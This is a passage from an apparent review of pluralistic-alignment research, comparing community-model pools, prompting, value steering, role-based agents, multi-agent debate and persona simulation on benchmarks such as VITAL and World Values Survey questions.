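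The pool leads in coverage under more than one entailment model. One of them scored ChatGPT at 55% with the pool, 24.7% on its own and 16.7% with prompting. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred the pool's answers to those of every baseline, with prompting the closest competitor. According to the paper's text, the pool's win rate was 45.8% higher than prompting's with human judges and 16.5% higher with GPT-4, but a figure caption lists the two numbers in the opposite order.

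### The rerun on health questions

VITAL contains 13,601 short situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Shetty and colleagues took them from existing collections, including Value Kaleidoscope, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and used a language model to select health items on which people disagree. Human annotators checked a tenth of the selection and judged about 80% of it health-related. Some of the rest, such as spanking one's children, is only indirectly related to health.

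Much of VITAL is the same kind of material that the 2024 experiments used, and the same entailment model measured coverage. But the prompts were better suited to each task. In the steerable mode, the model is instructed to reflect the specified value, right or duty. In the distributional mode, it is instructed to give confidence scores that match the real distribution of answers.

The results for aligned ChatGPT were very different:

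| Test on health questions | Plain | Prompted | Routing | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coverage | 26.70% | 32.22% | 18.84% | 18.06% |
| Steering by value (accuracy) | 65.6% | 69.8% | 44.9% | 47.0% |
| Steering by group (accuracy) | 54.5% | 58.6% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| Opinion polls (distance) | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.441 | 0.274 |
| Moral scenarios (distance) | 0.262 | 0.193 | 0.290 | 0.214 |

Each situation in the Overton test has about seven values, of which the prompted model expressed roughly two and the pool roughly one. With Gemma 7B as the main model, coverage was 38.60% without the prompt, 40.61% with it and 22.18% with the pool. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared 100 pairs of answers, and both showed their strongest preference for prompting over the pool.

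VITAL's text overstates this result. It claims that plain and prompted models beat the pool for all eight main models, both aligned and unaligned, but its coverage table shows three exceptions. The pool beat both plain and prompted answers with the unaligned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT. With aligned Llama 3 8B, it beat the plain model (24.5% against 18.9%) but lost to the prompted one (27.4%). Among aligned models, which are the ones people use as assistants, prompting won all eight comparisons.

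When asked to answer as a member of a demographic group, the plain model was more accurate than the pool for all eight aligned models. Steering by value gave mixed results that depended on the main model.

The distributional results are closer to those of 2024. The pool came closest to the poll answers for six of the eight aligned models, and to the moral-scenario targets for four. The average distance from the polls across the eight was 0.37 for both the plain and the prompted models, and 0.32 with the pool. The unaligned plain models did better than any of these, averaging 0.26, and adding the pool did not change that average.

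This pattern suggests that in the distributional mode the pool mostly undoes the overconfidence of aligned models. In VITAL, the pool raised aligned ChatGPT's entropy from 0.32 to 1.06. If an unaligned model is available, a researcher simulating a survey may do as well using it without the pool.

### Does the health domain explain the difference?

Shetty and colleagues conclude that the pool is a general solution that struggles in specialised domains. The explanation is plausible, since the six community models learned from political news and Reddit. But it has a testable consequence. Routing uses the same community models, so if their comments were unsuitable for health questions, routing should also have done worse in VITAL than in 2024. Both papers report accuracy in steering by value for five of the same aligned models:

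| Main model | Routing, 2024 | Routing, VITAL | Pool, 2024 | Pool, VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.2% | 35.5% | 48.3% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.0% | 35.2% | 52.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 39.7% | 41.7% | 46.2% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 41.8% |
| ChatGPT | 45.5% | 44.9% | 73.0% | 47.0% |

Routing scored almost the same in both papers, but the pool scored lower in VITAL, where it did about as well as routing. The subject matter doesn't easily explain this. It seems more likely that the two groups ran the steerable procedure differently, so that in VITAL choosing among finished comments had no advantage over choosing a community model in advance. The papers' descriptions of the procedure are too similar to show what the difference was.

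A later rerun on the original datasets supports the same conclusion. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the pool with Llama 2 13B on samples of 1,000 items per task. Steering accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 52.2% for steering by value and 50.8% for steering by group in the original paper. Coverage was 22.2%, compared with 29.4%. Distributional distance was 0.56, about twice the original figures, and a different logarithm base would explain only a small part of the difference.

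These were not health questions, so something other than the health domain must have lowered the scores. But this is not fully independent confirmation, because Anudeex Shetty and Usman Naseem worked on both VITAL and VISPA, and the two reruns may share code. VISPA also proposes a competing system. A replication by a group with no method of its own would be stronger evidence than either rerun.

### Short answers and lost comments

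In the Overton mode, part of the difference in coverage comes from length, because each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to cover more values. ChatGPT averaged 11.6 sentences when prompted, 5.2 with the pool and 9.2 with neither. With the pool, it often packed several arguments into one sentence.

We can make a rough correction. Suppose each sentence independently has the same probability p of matching a given value. An answer of n sentences then has an expected coverage of

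c = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

ChatGPT with the pool reached a coverage of c = 0.181 in n = 5.2 sentences, which gives p ≈ 3.7% per sentence, compared with p ≈ 3.3% for the prompted model. Each of the pool's sentences therefore covered slightly more on average. At the prompted model's length, the pool would reach a coverage of about 36%, compared with the prompted model's 32%.

The same calculation for all eight aligned models puts the pool ahead for four and behind for four. The correction raises the pool's average coverage from 20% to 30%, compared with 30.5% for the prompted models. This is generous to the pool, because each extra sentence in a real answer tends to add less that is new. Users also receive the answer the system wrote, however short. Still, the result suggests that VITAL's large gap in coverage mostly reflects differences in answer length. A fairer test would ask every system for answers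 of the same length.

Some views were missing from the comments themselves, so length can't explain everything. One situation in VITAL concerns a person who wants to donate a kidney despite having only one. The prompted answer mentions unequal access to healthcare and notes that some cultures and religions object to organ donation. The pool's answer recommends getting medical advice and thinking carefully about the risks. Shetty and colleagues checked the six comments and found that none mentioned autonomy or religious belief, so the main model had no such points to include. The pool's answer on taking narcotic drugs for severe pain also lacked a cultural perspective.

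The prompted answer on the kidney is not obviously better advice. It says that cultural and religious beliefs "may also play a role", which could be said of almost any medical decision. Neither printed answer warns that a person with no kidneys needs dialysis or a transplant to survive. Mentioning religion raises an answer's coverage score, but omitting this warning does not lower it.

Much of the relevant material in the comments never reached the final answers. The same entailment model found 47.8% of the listed values somewhere in the six comments, a higher share than in any aligned model's final answers. ChatGPT's answers with the pool covered 18.1%. Six comments have many more sentences than one answer, so length inflates this figure too, but the main model clearly discarded some relevant material. Shetty and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a bias towards comments in certain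 positions in the prompt. If so, shuffling the comments or summarising them in stages might help more than training better community models.

Replacing the political pool with models for different continents raised coverage by 2.5 points with Llama 2 7B, 1.3 with Llama 3 8B and 0.1 with Gemma 7B. Using a mental-health version of Llama 2 7B as the main model lowered the pool's coverage from 15.2% to 12.0%. Neither experiment tested community models trained on the views of groups that disagree about medicine, such as religious communities with different positions on transplants, so the value of a pool that fits the domain remains unknown.

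### When a stronger main model doesn't need the help

In VITAL's tests of steering by value, adding a pool of community models tended to help weaker main models and hurt stronger ones. The three aligned Llama 2 models scored between 20% and 34% without a pool, and all scored about 35% with one. Llama 3 8B, ChatGPT and the two Qwen2.5 models scored between 64% and 72% without a pool, and between 42% and 58% with one.

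In this mode, each answer depends on a comment from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The comment can improve the main model's judgement on values it handles poorly, but on values it already handles well, a vague or mistaken comment may turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 2024 results show a weaker version of this pattern. Compared with prompting, the pool added 24 points for Llama 2 13B, 7 for ChatGPT and only 1 for Llama 3 8B.

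Coverage in 2024 followed a different pattern. The pool helped Llama 2 70B a great deal but did not help Llama 2 7B. Summarising six comments takes skill, so a stronger main model can make better use of them. None of these experiments used a main model released in 2026. A current model would probably write a better summary than ChatGPT did, but it would also supply more of the arguments on its own, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

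In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) present direct evidence that alignment training already gives a single model some of what an Overton pool is meant to provide. They compared Llama 2 7B before and after alignment on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics. They drew five answers to each question from each model and had GPT-4 classify the answers as yes, no, both or other. The unaligned model usually took one side, which varied between samples. The aligned model presented both sides much more often, and its answers were more consistent with each other.

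The aligned answers were also about eleven times as long. Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems they shared by the number that appeared in either. This similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.36 after alignment. Samples from the aligned model therefore looked more alike, but each one contained more of the range of views.

Alignment could remove unusual opinions along with the variation. Lake and colleagues looked for content in the unaligned model's answers that was missing from the aligned model's answer, using a second set of 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. Most of that content came from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful, so they conclude that alignment loses little useful information. That conclusion may not hold for minority views, because GPT-4 is also aligned and may rate an unfamiliar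 opinion as unhelpful.

They also showed that prompts can produce much of this change. When they gave the unaligned model three example questions with good answers, its answers became longer, better and more similar to each other, although less so than the aligned model's. A developer who wants an Overton answer can therefore get closer to one without fine-tuning.

VITAL's results show the same shift, although the study was not designed to look for it. For all eight plain models, the aligned version covered more values than the unaligned one, with ChatGPT rising from 12.7% to 26.7%. But the aligned versions matched the poll answers less closely, with the average distance growing from 0.26 to 0.37. The pool had helped with matching poll answers but lost to prompting on covering values.

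### Steering one model towards different values

VISPA also collects several comments, but it doesn't use community models. A single model writes every comment, each time with its internal state shifted towards a different value, and a separate main model combines them. For each question, an entailment model scores the relevance of 31 values from psychology, ethics and AI safety, including tradition, utilitarianism, honour and fairness, and the system keeps the top six.

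To shift a model towards a value, Zheng and colleagues first generate pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value. Keeping the scenario constant is meant to prevent the method from picking up the topic instead of the stance. At each of several middle layers, the model represents a text as a long vector h. A small classifier, called a probe, learns to tell the two kinds of text apart:

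P(h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The vector w points in the direction along which the probe's confidence in the value grows fastest. While the model writes its comment, the system adds a multiple of the unit vector v = w/‖w‖ to the hidden state:

h′ = h + εv

It picks the smallest ε for which the probe's confidence reaches a threshold P₀. Since w·v = ‖w‖, this means

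ε = [log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)] / ‖w‖

whenever the confidence is below the threshold. For example, if w·h + b is −1, ‖w‖ is 2 and P₀ is 0.9, then ε is about 1.6. If the text already expresses the value strongly enough, no shift is necessary. This requires access to the internal state of the model that writes the comments, but the main model can still be a commercial one.

On VITAL's Overton test, ChatGPT with VISPA covered 34.85% of the values. Zheng and colleagues compare this with 26.70% for plain ChatGPT, 18.06% for the community pool and 21.14% for EthosAgents, a system of prompted roles. They omit VITAL's prompted baseline, which reached 32.22%. VISPA still scores higher than both the plain and prompted versions of all seven main models they tested, but for five of them it beats the better version by only 2 to 3.3 points. VITAL's one-sentence prompt raised ChatGPT's score by more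 than that and also made its answers 2.4 sentences longer, so a small difference in length could account for much of VISPA's lead.

Two people who had not worked on the project also compared answers to 100 scenarios. VISPA won 84% of its comparisons with the plain model and 65% of those with the community pool. This suggests, indirectly, that they preferred the pool's answers to the plain model's, the opposite of what coverage and the human judges in VITAL indicated. The evaluation did not include a prompted model.

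It is also unclear how much the choice of values matters. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the six most relevant values with six random ones, average coverage across six main models fell only from 36.7% to 34.7%. Distributional distance changed more, rising from 0.23 to 0.27. Most of the benefit for coverage therefore seems to come from having six comments with different slants, regardless of what those slants are.

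VISPA's selections can be odd. For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save a hundred babies from cancer, Value Kaleidoscope lists environmental protection, property rights, the rule of law and the protection of life, whereas VISPA chose benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. VISPA included harmfulness in its top six for 66% of the Overton situations, but selected ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity, for fewer than 1%.

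VISPA's results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model represents communities. Value Kaleidoscope is a test of which values apply to a situation, so a system that writes one comment per value has an advantage. A religious community's view of transplants combines values, beliefs and local experience, and no single direction in the list of 31 is likely to capture all of these.

### Describing a community in the prompt

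The obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to tell a good general model what the community is like. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested this approach with 17 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Their 12,149 test items come from 6,919 Reddit communities. They used another language model to summarise each community's values and ways of talking from its popular posts and comments, then gave the tested model this profile with a post and several real replies.

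The first task is to pick the reply that the community liked best. There are four replies on average, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest at 40.3%, followed by GPT-4o at 38.6%. The correct answers are estimated from Reddit votes, which depend on timing and humour as well as on what a community values, so a perfect score is probably impossible. Even so, a summary in the prompt is clearly not enough for a model to represent a community reliably.

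The second task is to predict how the community's approval divides among the replies. Lin and Wei report the Jensen-Shannon divergence, not the distance. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence, 0.113, but its ranking of the replies was almost unrelated to the real one, and it identified the most popular reply less than 10% of the time. This is probably because it predicted nearly equal approval for every reply. Grok-4 had almost the same divergence, 0.114, but identified the most popular reply 35% of the time, a difference that the divergence alone would not show.

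In another task, the model has to name the community from the replies and their shares of approval. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the shares, so it mostly recognised communities by their topics and vocabulary. A model can identify a community and still be poor at predicting what that community will approve of.

Models also did better when the prompt contained the community's actual conversations instead of a summary, and worse on communities with few subscribers. Both findings suggest that a short description omits things that matter, especially for groups the model knows little about. A community model is fine-tuned on the original texts, so it could have an advantage there, but CommunityBench did not include a pool of these models.

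Lin and Wei fine-tuned a single Qwen2.5 7B model on preferences from many Reddit communities, then had it predict how individuals would answer sociological surveys. Its predictions were more accurate than those made by prompting with a person's demographic details. This is evidence for training on what communities write and approve of, but it does not show that each community needs its own model, because they all shared one.

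## What changes when agents are given roles or debate with one another?

Lin and Wei described one community at a time in a prompt, but a developer can build a pool of agents this way. A single general model writes all the comments, and each prompt gives it a different role. This requires no fine-tuning or texts from the community, and adding an agent takes only a paragraph of instructions. Some systems also let the agents read and answer each other's comments, which the community models in *Modular Pluralism* never do.

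### Roles invented for each question

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* proposes EthosAgents, a system that creates six new roles for every health question. A large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, reads the situation and gives each role a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stake in the matter. One is the "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who values collective wellbeing, has a duty to reduce harm to the population and represents public health systems. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, then writes a comment in each role. After that, the three modes work as they do with community models.

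EthosAgents produced utilitarian, libertarian, communitarian, duty-based and care-based comments on a person who refuses the COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons. The pool of community models gave an answer that mostly affirmed individual choice.

On VITAL's Overton test, EthosAgents covered more values than the community pool with all seven main models, and more than the plain model with five. The paper leaves out VITAL's prompted baseline. Adding it back changes the result for at least three of the main models:

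| Value coverage | Plain | Prompted | Community pool | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

EthosAgents did best with Qwen2.5 7B, where coverage rose from 32.4% for the plain model to 44.3%. The result for Qwen2.5 14B is uncertain because the paper gives 42.7% in one table and 25.5% in another for what seems to be the same set-up. The plain 14B model scored 31.3%, so the lower figure would mean that EthosAgents reduced coverage.

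It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having several roles. With Qwen2.5 7B, a single role raised coverage to 38.0%, achieving nearly half of the total improvement, and three roles did almost as well as six (43.7% against 44.3%). One role can't provide several views, so it probably helps by giving the main model extra material on the case. The role descriptions mattered more. Cutting each one to a name, a core value and a right or duty lowered coverage with six roles to 36.4%.

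In the steerable mode, EthosAgents with ChatGPT answered 64.8% of VITAL's questions correctly. VITAL reports separate scores for steering by value and by group. Combining them gives about 47% for the community pool and 64% to 67% for prompting, depending on the weighting. So EthosAgents did much better than the pool here, but had no clear advantage over prompting.

The paper reports that EthosAgents also came closer to the target distributions than the plain model, routing or the pool did, whichever main model it used. But the model that writes the comments seems to make a large difference. On the moral scenarios, ChatGPT's distance from the target was 0.242 with comments by Qwen2.5 7B and 0.163 with comments by the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Prompting had achieved 0.193, better than the first but worse than the second. Accuracy in steering by group also rose with the larger model, from 49.9%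 to 74.0%. Coverage didn't reliably improve, and for ChatGPT it fell slightly.

### Simulated focus groups

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a Python library for building groups of agents, can base its agents on real survey respondents, whereas a role such as "Public Health Steward" has no members to survey. It picks a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a survey of American citizens, and turns that person's demographic details and political views into a prompt. The survey's weights determine how likely each respondent is to be picked, so a large group of agents resembles the citizen population in its recorded traits. This resemblance does not show that the agents answer as those people would.

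The user then chooses a structure, which determines whose comments each agent receives. In an ensemble, the agents work separately. In a chain, each one builds on the comments before it, and in a debate two agents take turns. A graph lets the user specify every connection, including ones that give an agent more influence. In one of the library's examples, several agents criticise a company's email about a workplace incident. The agents for human resources, public relations and a new employee each receive a comment from an agent based on a female survey respondent before writing their own. Agents are also given an instruction on how to use the comments they receive, for example by preferring rational arguments to emotional ones. Finally, a moderator (another model, which takes no part in the discussion) can summarise the results.

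Ashkinaze and colleagues tested the library by having GPT-4o devise solar panel companies that would appeal to American conservatives. In the baseline, they told the model it was an expert copywriter and asked for a specific product in 50 words. In the Plurals version, ten simulated conservatives first described the features they would personally want, and a moderator with the copywriter's instructions turned their comments into a 50-word idea. Twenty real conservatives each compared 15 pairs of ideas and chose the Plurals version 88% of the time.

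In earlier trials, the direct request produced ideological pitches, such as a company founded by a veteran. The simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical things. This explanation is sensible, but it also suggests that asking a single model what practical features a homeowner would want could work as well with less computation. The experiment didn't test that method.

Two further experiments used Claude Sonnet and a stronger baseline that reasoned step by step. Real liberals preferred the Plurals proposals 69% of the time for charter schools and 66% for homeless shelters. In both experiments, three simulated liberals criticised a first draft and another agent revised it, while the baseline did not revise its proposals. Some of the improvement could therefore come from revising the draft, regardless of the critics' assigned identities.

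These experiments measured whether people liked the result, which is useful to somebody writing a proposal but isn't direct evidence that the agents represented conservatives or liberals accurately. A moderator could write an appealing pitch from ten comments even if no conservative would recognise those comments as their own.

### A debate about etiquette

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) studies debates between two different language models that have no assigned roles. Neither model represents a culture, so they aren't community agents in the sense used so far. The idea is that models with different training data will make different mistakes.

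The test uses NormAd-ETI, a collection of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each story comes with a country and a relevant norm, and the model must decide whether the characters' behaviour follows the norm ("yes"), violates it ("no") or does neither. If the norm is that guests take off their shoes, and a guest in the story keeps them on, the correct answer is "no".

In a debate, two models each read the country, the norm and the story, and decide independently. Each then writes feedback on the other's decision, and makes a final decision with both initial decisions and both pieces of feedback in its prompt. If the two agree, their answer stands, even if it is wrong. If they disagree, a larger judge model reads the whole debate and decides.

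In a second version, each model makes an initial decision, then chooses whether to write feedback for the other model, as before, or reflect on its own answer.

Ki and colleagues used seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which make 21 pairs. Two of the models were trained mainly on English, three on English plus Korean or Chinese, and two on a wider range of languages. The judge was Gemma 2 27B. To compare cultures, they sorted the countries into eight groups and divided the accuracy for each group by the accuracy for the English-speaking countries, which was the highest overall. A ratio of 1, or parity, means the two accuracies are equal.

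| Method | Average accuracy | Average parity |
|---|---|---|
| One model, without the norm | 48.6% | 0.905 |
| One model, with the norm | 66.9% | 0.960 |
| One model, with the norm and self-reflection | 68.9% | 0.969 |
| Debate | 76.3% | 0.972 |
| Choice of reflection or debate | 75.6% | 0.958 |
| Judge alone, with the norm | 79.2% | 0.964 |

Putting the norm in the prompt produced the largest improvement, 18 points. Debate added another 9 points. About half of that gain came from the exchange itself, since the debaters' own final decisions were right 71.7% of the time on average, and the other half came from the judge's rulings when the debaters disagreed.

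The judge alone was more accurate than the average debate. Only two of the 21 pairs beat it in the standard version, both with 79.7% accuracy, and the best pair in the second version reached 80.4%. A developer who can run the judge would usually do as well or better by asking it directly. But debate also improved the debaters' own answers, as Ki and colleagues point out, which matters if the larger judge model is too expensive to use on every question.

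They also report that both debaters were right on 29.5% of stories before the exchange and 63.7% after it. This increase probably overstates the effect of debate. If each model is right about 67% of the time when working alone, both must be right on at least 34% of stories, even if their mistakes never overlap. The debaters therefore seem to have started below their usual accuracy, and some of the increase may only be a return to it.

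Letting the models choose had mixed effects. Gemma 2 and EXAONE 3 formed the best pair, but InternLM 2.5 dropped from 67.8% on its own to 28.3% when paired with Gemma 2. The judge corrected most of these failures, so the final average barely changed.

Parity between cultural groups followed a similar pattern to accuracy. Supplying the norm raised parity from 0.824 to 0.937 for the African-Islamic group and from 0.831 to 0.931 for Orthodox Europe. Debate raised it only a little further, to 0.952 and 0.950. The best pair for parity, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, averaged 0.994. With only 30 to 40 stories per country, small differences between groups may not mean much. The debates also required less cultural knowledge than normal use would, because the norm that decides each case was already supplied.

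### Agents for different countries give similar answers

Accuracy on questions like these doesn't reveal whether a pool as a whole preserves the differences between cultures. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, measured this directly. They assigned each agent a country in its prompt and had it answer 223 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey. The options on each question run in order, for example from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so an agent's answers form a list of numbers. For two agents with answers x and y, the diversity is

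Div(x, y) = √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)² / √ΣΔₖ²

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k. The diversity of a system is the average over all pairs of agents, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the formula squares the differences, a few large disagreements count for a lot. On two questions with four options each, a pair of agents that agree completely on one and take opposite extremes on the other would score 71.

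A second version of the measure keeps only the shortest set of links that connects all the agents, so that one outlier does not count several times. It gives similar results.

Alignment is 1 minus the same distance, measured between each agent's answers and the most common answers in its country. A system can score fairly well on alignment but have little diversity if all its agents give moderate answers that are not far from any country's.

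The main experiment used agents for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and repeated the survey with 18 underlying models. The most common human answers in these five countries have a diversity score of 44.1. No system with a single underlying model reached that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.1, and the lowest score was 20.4. Newer models didn't reliably score higher, since GPT-5.4 scored 25.1 and the older GPT-5 mini 31.4. Some of this diversity is randomness in the models' answers, which Xu and colleagues estimate would produce a score between 7 and 15 by itself.

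The human figure may exaggerate how much the countries differ. Two countries with nearly identical opinions could have most common answers at opposite extremes, for example if 30% strongly agree and 28% strongly disagree in one country and the shares are reversed in the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single model response and a majority vote of many people are not fully comparable. The 8-point gap is therefore a rough estimate, though the differences among the models don't depend on the human figure.

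Across the 18 systems, the correlation between diversity and alignment was −0.12. With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. The individual cases are more convincing. Grok-3's agents gave answers close to those typical of their countries but also similar to each other's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents gave more varied and less accurate answers. Diversity therefore doesn't guarantee good representation, because agents can differ from each other in ways that the countries do not.

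Using different models for different countries helped somewhat. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) ways of assigning models to the five agents. The most diverse combination beat the best single-model system by 1.65 points, and another improved on a comparable single-model system in both diversity and alignment. Because they selected these two from so many candidates and measured the gains on the same survey questions, the gains would probably be smaller on new questions.

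Changing the countries didn't close the gap either. The researchers tried all 11,628 sets of five countries from a list of 19 with three recent models, and the highest diversity they found was between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model. As they added more agents, the systems fell further behind human populations from the same number of countries.

Each agent then answered the question again after receiving the other four agents' previous answers. After one round, diversity had fallen in every system tested, by 1.27 points on average, and four more rounds never restored it. Alignment generally rose slightly. The loss of diversity is small compared with the original gap, so most of the similarity between the agents existed before they interacted.

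In a final experiment, Xu and colleagues examined how diversity might affect a group decision. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each chose four of 13 public projects, in areas such as health, migration and the environment, and repeated the choice 20 times. The researchers compared the least diverse set of five countries with the most diverse one. The first concentrated its 400 votes on a few projects, and the second spread them much more widely. Two other models showed the same trend. But the two sets contain different countries, whose people may want different things, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that diversity caused the difference.

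### When disagreement is a mistake and when it is the answer

Debate suits the etiquette test because each story has one correct label. If one model answers "yes" and the other "no", at least one is wrong, and debate may reveal which. Agreement is then a sensible goal, provided that the models don't agree on the wrong answer.

In the distributional mode, the system is supposed to report the disagreement. In the example of the city centre and its cars, probabilities of 0.7 for the centre, 0.6 for the suburbs and 0.4 for the villages gave the correct total of 0.55. Suppose the agents now debate, and the villages' figure rises to 0.7 because the case for cleaner air is well written and two of the three agents support it. The city's total rises to 0.67, although no villager has changed their mind.

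Debate can make a system lose its steerability on a question even when its distributional accuracy is unaffected. If all three figures converge on 0.55, the city's result is still perfect, but a user who asks for the villages' view now gets the city's average.

A debate can also improve a community agent. If the villages' agent lacks the information that the plan includes a new bus line, supplying it might bring the agent's answer closer to what informed villagers think. This kind of correction is hard to separate from conformity. Xu and colleagues found a slight rise in alignment, which suggests that both happen at once. However, their study doesn't compare the agents with the full spread of opinion in each country, so the harm to the distributional mode is a reasonable inference that still needs a direct test.

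For now, the safest design is probably to let agents exchange facts but to collect each community's opinion without revealing the others' answers. Plurals already allows this, since agents in an ensemble don't see one another's answers.

### Do prompted roles misrepresent people?

Both roles and debates rely on a model's ability to answer as a member of some group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that the usual way of training models makes this harder. Text on the internet rarely records who wrote it. When it does mention an identity, such as "a blind person", the writer often doesn't share that identity. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore reproduce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say.

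To test this, Wang and colleagues compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were more like the participants' own answers or the imitations.

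When asked what life is like for members of a group, the models gave answers for White people that were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The effect also appeared for some groups on topics such as immigration. For example, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a phrase was offensive, so the problem depends on both the group and the question.

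Their second concern is flattening, in which a model's answers for a group cluster around one typical member and leave out differences within the group. This tends to happen because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. They also object that asking for "a woman's view" assumes that gender explains a person's opinion. These errors matter more for groups that others have long spoken for, such as disabled people, who have often had less say in policy than their relatives and carers.

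The four models date from 2023, and current ones may do better. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in models trained the same way, but make no claim about training on text whose authors' identities are known. This is an argument for fine-tuned community models, at least those trained on text by the community's own members. Such models could still portray their community as more uniform than it is, because they too learn to predict the most likely text.

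Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that prompted agents can misrepresent and stereotype people, but argue that this harm should be weighed against the alternative, which may be that nobody considers the group's perspective at all. They don't intend Plurals to replace real participants, and they encourage users to check its output with members of the group, as they did themselves. They also try to keep members of a group from sounding too alike by giving each agent many details about a person. Agents based on full survey profiles gave more varied answers than agents told only their ideology in all comparisons using Claude Sonnet and 95% of those using GPT-4o. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that this result is almost true by definition, and varied answers can still be wrong.

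The reply works best for early drafts. A housing group that would otherwise consult nobody may learn something from three simulated neighbours, and can still ask real ones later. The reply is much weaker if the group uses the simulation as a reason not to ask them. Wang and colleagues largely agree about the first case, since they accept that simulated answers may sometimes supplement real ones. They suggest two partial remedies for such cases. One is to give the model a name typical of a group instead of a label, which brought its answers for Black men and women closer to those of real participants. The other is to raise the randomness of the output, which is meant to make the answers more varied.

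### Who may speak for a community?

Even when an agent is accurate, it is unclear who gave it the right to represent anyone. In EthosAgents, DeepSeek-R1 decides which six interests matter in a medical case. In Plurals, the user chooses the agents, and Xu and colleagues chose which countries to include, in each case without asking the people concerned.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, call the choice of roles "a governance decision" that a system shouldn't simply infer from what a user types. They distinguish a role from a persona, which only imitates a type of person. They define a role as having obligations, permitted sources of evidence, limits on its authority, relations to other roles, and conditions under which it must defer to another role or call in a human. They say the system should record why it activated each role and whether anyone objected,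 and let users find out which populations and sources contributed to an answer.

Their example is a patient with worsening chronic pain who has to wait six weeks for a specialist and can't afford more time off work. The system activates a clinical role, a patient advocate and a role that accounts for the clinic's limited appointments. Each makes a recommendation and has to respond to the others. A stated rule then settles the conflict by putting medical risk first if there is evidence of possible harm and letting the patient's circumstances influence the choice among the safe options. The result might be advice to contact the clinic for reassessment, with an explanation of how the system took the patient's work into account.

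This is a conceptual paper without experiments, so it is unknown whether models would stay within such limits. The approach also fits institutions better than communities. A clinic can appoint a patient advocate, define the job and replace someone who does it badly. No comparable body can appoint an agent for Nigeria or for women, and any organisation that tried would face objections from some of the people it claimed to represent. Ratto and colleagues advise that systems keep institutional roles separate from demographic identities, and not infer protected identities unless they are relevant and the user has provided them.

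Their proposal mainly gives communities a way to object, since developers should revise a role when the people it concerns report that it misrepresents them. For that to work, those people must be able to see what the agent wrote in their name. If a system shows only the main model's summary, without attributing its points to anyone, users have very little to contest.

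## Can the agents' judgements be used to train a model?

In all the systems described so far, the agents comment while the main model is answering, and each comment affects only one answer. A developer could also use the agents as judges during training. Each agent would rate the model's draft answers on behalf of its community, and training would push the model towards answers with good ratings. The developer could then switch the agents off, so answering would take no extra computation. But the judgements change the model's parameters and so affect every later answer. A developer who discovers that one agent misrepresents its community can't correct the model just by removing that agent, and adding a community means training again.

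*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) supports this idea, although it is about human raters. It argues that balanced answers don't require balanced raters, because several people with clear and different standpoints can correct each other's blind spots. The argument draws on the philosophy of science, where critics with different backgrounds often notice different errors. But a training algorithm usually receives only a number and can't reply to its critics as a scientist can. Whether one-sided judges produce a balanced model therefore depends on how the developer turns their judgements into that number.

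### Four ways to combine the ratings

Suppose a user asks what the city from the earlier example should do about cars in its centre. The model drafts three answers, each recommending a different plan, and the three community agents rate them from 0 to 10:

| Recommended plan | Centre (30%) | Suburbs (30%) | Villages (40%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the centre to all private cars | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
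| Close it, but exempt villagers' cars | 8 | 4 | 10 | 7.3 | 4 |
| Close it only at weekends | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

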